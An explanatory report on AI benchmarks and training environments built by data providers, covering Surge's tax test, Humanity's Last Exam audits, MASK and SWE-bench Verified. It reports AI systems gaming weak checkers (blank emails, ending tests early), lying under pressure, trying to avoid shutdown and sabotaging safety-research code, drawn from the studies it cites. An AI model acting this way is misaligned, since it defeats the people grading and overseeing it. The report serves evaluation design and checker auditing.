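Experts are still the right source on what a profession considers acceptable. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes having several experts separately apply the same written standards. Senior experts then review the disagreements and revise the standards. Only after that step, the researchers test whether an AI judge makes the same decisions. A team that can afford 100 hours of a specialist's time would do well to spend those hours on a few dozen disputed cases, with enough time to look things up, and leave the routine cases to the AI judge.

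## Benchmarks and training environments made by providers

Providers now publish benchmarks and sell ready-made training environments, so an alignment team doesn't have to commission its own expert questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. The same tasks can often serve as a training environment.

Surge AI moved quickly into making benchmarks and training environments. Contrary Research counted eight public Surge benchmarks in August 2026, on subjects including chart reading, advanced mathematics and writing. That month Surge combined them into a single ranking, the Tuesday Work Index. Its specialists already wrote rubrics for AI labs, so it had most of what such tests require. Training environments probably bring in far more money than the public benchmarks. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments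 in one year, which is close to Surge's total revenue in 2024.

A team that uses a provider's benchmark or training environment accepts the provider's decisions, such as what counts as a good answer and which mistakes lower the score, so it needs to know how the provider built the product.

### How Surge built a tax test

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) presents 50 tax assignments for AI agents, in eight areas of practice that range from family returns to corporate transactions. An assignment goes through roughly five steps:

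1. A tax expert starts from a situation in real practice and writes a client's request. In one assignment, Anna has moved out of her condo and asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027.
2. The expert prepares the client's records. A typical assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123. Most of the 1,789 files are PDFs, but they also include spreadsheets, emails and a photograph of a handwritten receipt.
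3. The expert works out what a good result would contain and writes the criteria for scoring it.
4. Experts review the task in three layers to check that it is correct, complete and solvable.
5. Models attempt the assignment. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95 percent of the criteria.

Anna's case shows why Surge used a rubric instead of a single correct answer. Either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax. But she must have lived in the condo for two of the five years before the sale, so she could lose the exclusion if she sells after August 2027. OpenAI's Astra failed to identify this deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five. If the answer key had been only "either date", both models would have received full marks.

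Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.2 percent. An agent with a low pass rate can still get most of the work right. On a rubric with 40 criteria, for example, an agent may miss only two, so one that meets each criterion 87.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, will pass just 11 percent of its attempts.

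The order of the top three models means little. If each model made five attempts at each of the 50 assignments, the top three passed 27, 24 and 23 of their 250 attempts, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

An alignment team could get more from the files than from the ranking, because experts have already done the expensive work of making the records realistic. In another assignment, the owner of a silo-services company believes it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows crews working in five states. The team could add an email in which the client tells the agent to ignore the log, and see whether the agent objects or quietly leaves out the evidence.

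### Environments that react to the agent

A simulated workplace takes more work to build if the agent can change things in it. In an example from 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The ferocious AI data companies", 2026), a boss asks for a trip to be arranged so he can see somebody in Shanghai next week, without saying who. The agent has to work out who the person is from old messages, find a free day and book the travel. The supplier therefore builds a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond when the agent uses them. It must also reset everything before the next attempt and keep data from simultaneous attempts separate.

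Some suppliers instead deliver a recording of one route through the task. An agent can imitate that route, but the recording doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had tried a different one. Suppliers also buy the records of bankrupt companies to make the simulation realistic. Humanlaya, a Chinese firm, looks for companies that had about 100 people at their peak.

A program called a harness runs an agent through such a task by passing the agent's actions to the simulated software and returning the results. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes tasks that need tens or hundreds of these exchanges. Each task sits in a container, an isolated package of files and software, and grading may need a second container and an AI judge. Keeping the grading separate from the task's container makes it harder for an agent to tamper with its grade.

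Trial runs are needed to catch faults in the simulation, because a buyer who looks only at the scores would blame the model for the resulting failures. According to 虎嗅网, models in 2025 often failed because the underlying system had broken down, though this has become less common.

### How a faulty checker rewards cheating

If the automatic checker for the Shanghai trip tests only whether the mail program reports that a message was sent, it will pass an agent that wrote to the wrong person or forgot the attachment. An agent that sends a blank email would pass every time, while one that tries to do the job properly would pass 70 percent of the time, because real work sometimes goes wrong.

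In a simplified model of training, the agent uses each method more or less often in proportion to the reward it earned in the last round. If the agent starts by sending blank emails in 5 percent of attempts, their share after one round is

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.07

The agent cheats more than half the time after nine rounds and more than 98 percent of the time after 20. Meanwhile, its average score rises from about 72 percent to over 99 percent, so a researcher who watches only the score will think training is going well.

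An imperfect checker can still prevent this. If it catches the blank email half the time, cheating gets less reward than honest work and disappears. But on an assignment as hard as Surge's tax work, an honest attempt may succeed only one time in ten, so a trick that gets past the checker one time in five would get more reward on average. Hard environments therefore need better checkers than easy ones. A checker that rejects good work also encourages cheating, because it lowers the reward for honest work.

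Experiments have found that learning to cheat can affect a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on mostly harmless tricks for fooling a grader. After this training, GPT-4.1 also tried to avoid being shut down and sometimes gave dangerous advice, although the training examples had taught it neither.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a test early so that it reported success. They then trained the model in coding environments from the company's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious requests, and in 12 percent of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research.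 Further RLHF on ordinary conversations improved its behavior in conversation, but some of the bad behavior remained when it worked as an agent.

The researchers had described the tricks to the model in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in normal training. But it shows that a bad checker can do more harm than just waste a training run. One simple remedy was to say in the training instructions that the tricks were acceptable. The model still used them, but the bad behavior spread much less.

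A buyer can look for faults in a checker before any training starts:

| Trial run | Result the buyer should see | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The checker rewards the starting state |
| A specialist's correct solution | Pass | The files, instructions or answer key contain an error |
| A correct solution by another route | Pass | The checker demands one particular method |
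| A deliberate shortcut, such as the blank email | Fail | An agent could learn to cheat |
| The same solution, graded ten times | The same score each time | The software or AI judge is unreliable |

The team should assign the shortcut run to someone who enjoys finding loopholes, or to a capable model told to score well without doing the work.

### Scale AI's work with the Center for AI Safety

Scale AI has built several tests with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The best known is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which came from a competition for experts. The competition offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the exam, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

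To build Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organizers tried more than 70,000 submissions on leading models and kept about 13,000 that the models couldn't answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees, hired through Scale's Outlier platform, helped reduce these to 2,700 public questions and a private set. The organizers then removed errors and questions that a web search could answer, added some replacements, and settled on 2,500.

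Models in the original paper scored between 2.7 and 13.4 percent. By autumn 2026 the top score on Scale's leaderboard was 54.8 percent. The exam measures knowledge and reasoning more than alignment, but models also have to state how confident they are. Two models on the leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but their calibration errors (the gap between confidence and accuracy) are 20 and 51 points. A safety team might care more about that difference in calibration than about the accuracy scores.

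*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), another joint project, tests honesty directly. A model that repeats a common misconception may be wrong without lying, so the researchers first ask each model neutral questions to find out what it believes. They then put it under pressure, for example by giving it the role of a press officer whose employer would benefit from a false statement. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the belief the model stated earlier. In the first results, larger models knew more but were no more honest, and leading models often lied under pressure.

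*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents can complete paid freelance projects. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture and video production, each with the client's brief and a professional's finished work. People judged whether a client would accept the agent's version. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Developers have since replaced those agents, so the figure is a starting point and a poor guide to current ones.

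Language models can sometimes write test questions in place of paid workers. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write 154 sets of test questions about behavior. Hired workers then judged whether the questions were relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. In these tests, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them, and more RLHF could strengthen a model's stated wish to avoid being shut down.

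Having a model write the questions and workers check them saves a lot of money, but workers who check one question at a time can't see what the set leaves out. A model might write 1,000 good questions about political flattery and none about flattery of a user's business plan, so someone on the team still has to list the situations the questions should cover.

### What the audits found

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with human experts and its own software. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers (± 3.7 points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, of which scientists had made only a few atoms. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are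 wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

The exam's makers put the error rate at 18 percent in their own review. On the health-related questions, the figure rose to 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted disagreement.

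Selecting questions that models fail probably made the errors more common. A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3 percent of submissions have a wrong key, and models fail 16 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, all 30 faulty ones and about 155 good ones would pass the difficulty filter. The error rate among the questions that passed would be about 16 percent, more than five times the original rate. Any provider that advertises questions "no model can solve" has this problem unless its experts carefully check the answers afterward.

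*Nature* published the exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), in January 2026. Other researchers later reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 as written, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 68 percent overall, 78 percent on reasoning and only 58 percent on knowledge. The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a version it keeps correcting and making harder, so anyone reporting a score has to say which version was used.

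SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was checked much more thoroughly from the start. It consists of 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests that determine whether a model's change is correct. OpenAI chose them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

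OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious faults. Those 82 make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. Another 26 problems had tests for features that the instructions didn't include. In one case, the instructions described a single bug but the tests covered three.

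If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, a model that worked honestly could score at most 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the instructions didn't mention. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which means the models had seen that material in training.

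OpenAI's audit focused on problems that a model often failed. This was a sensible way to find tests that reject correct work, but it could easily miss tests that accept bad work, because models would usually pass those. An alignment team worried about cheating should also audit a random sample of the solutions that passed.

### Sellers that rank their own customers

Surge has sold data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and its benchmarks rank models from some of these companies. It may be tempted to please a large customer, but it could also distort a ranking without favoring anyone. A lab whose model scores low on a Surge test learns that the model needs improvement, and Surge sells data that might help. So Surge has a reason to publish hard tests in fields where it has experts available.

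A lab that buys Surge's training tasks may do better on Surge's tests even if nobody leaks a question, because its model has learned what Surge's experts put in a rubric. The three Claude models at the top of the tax ranking may have benefited from this, or they may just be better at tax work. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what each lab bought, and Surge's contracts are secret.

Some evidence points against a simple bias. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Surge's GDP.pdf test itself. The test has 100 tasks based on long documents, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 percent, while the best Claude model scored 26.2 percent. If Surge were favoring one customer, that customer would probably have led both rankings.

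Mercor has a similar conflict of interest. Its *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. The estimate may well be roughly right, but Mercor sells evaluations that could fill the gap. The estimate is based on 29 benchmarks that Mercor chose, including its own, and Mercor says an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is.

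Meta's stake in Scale also creates a possible conflict of interest, and Alexandr Wang, who left Scale for Meta, co-authored the exam. There is no evidence that Meta received the private questions, but a safety organization that wants its results to convince Meta's rivals should run the models itself.

Despite these conflicts, providers can make tests that few alignment teams could afford. The experts behind Surge's tax test include an attorney with more than ten years' experience at PwC, Deloitte and Exxon. Providers also work faster, which matters because tests soon become too easy for the best models. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because the best models had nearly mastered it, and replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam a month later. If a university group needs two years to build a test, the test may be obsolete by the time it is finished. It makes sense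 to use the providers' work while guarding against its weaknesses.

Keeping test questions private is one protection against inflated scores. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 percent of its index on tests with private questions or answers, up from 40 percent in early September and 20 percent in the version before that. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists both GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond as public. Scale has a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam but doesn't report scores on it, so outsiders can't see whether models do worse on it than on the public questions. Private questions could also be sold, and 虎嗅网 passes on unconfirmed reports of companies buying test questions to climb the rankings.

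Outside audits are a second protection. A team can hire two specialists who have never worked for the provider to solve 30 randomly chosen tasks before seeing the answers. If they find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, so a team that needs more certainty has to check more tasks. A reward for each confirmed error in a public test would encourage other people to check it too.

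The third is disclosure of whether any lab in the ranking bought training data in the same field during the past year, which a provider can state without naming its customers. The buyer of an environment should ask the same question. Mercor makes some datasets for one lab and sells others to several, according to 虎嗅网, so the developer of the model under study may already have trained on the same material.

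If the provider won't answer, the team can write about 50 tasks of its own in the same format and test several models on them. If one model's score drops sharply, say from 60 percent on the provider's tasks to 35 percent on the team's, while the others barely change, that model has probably trained on something very close to the provider's test. If all the scores fall by the same amount, the team's tasks are probably harder.
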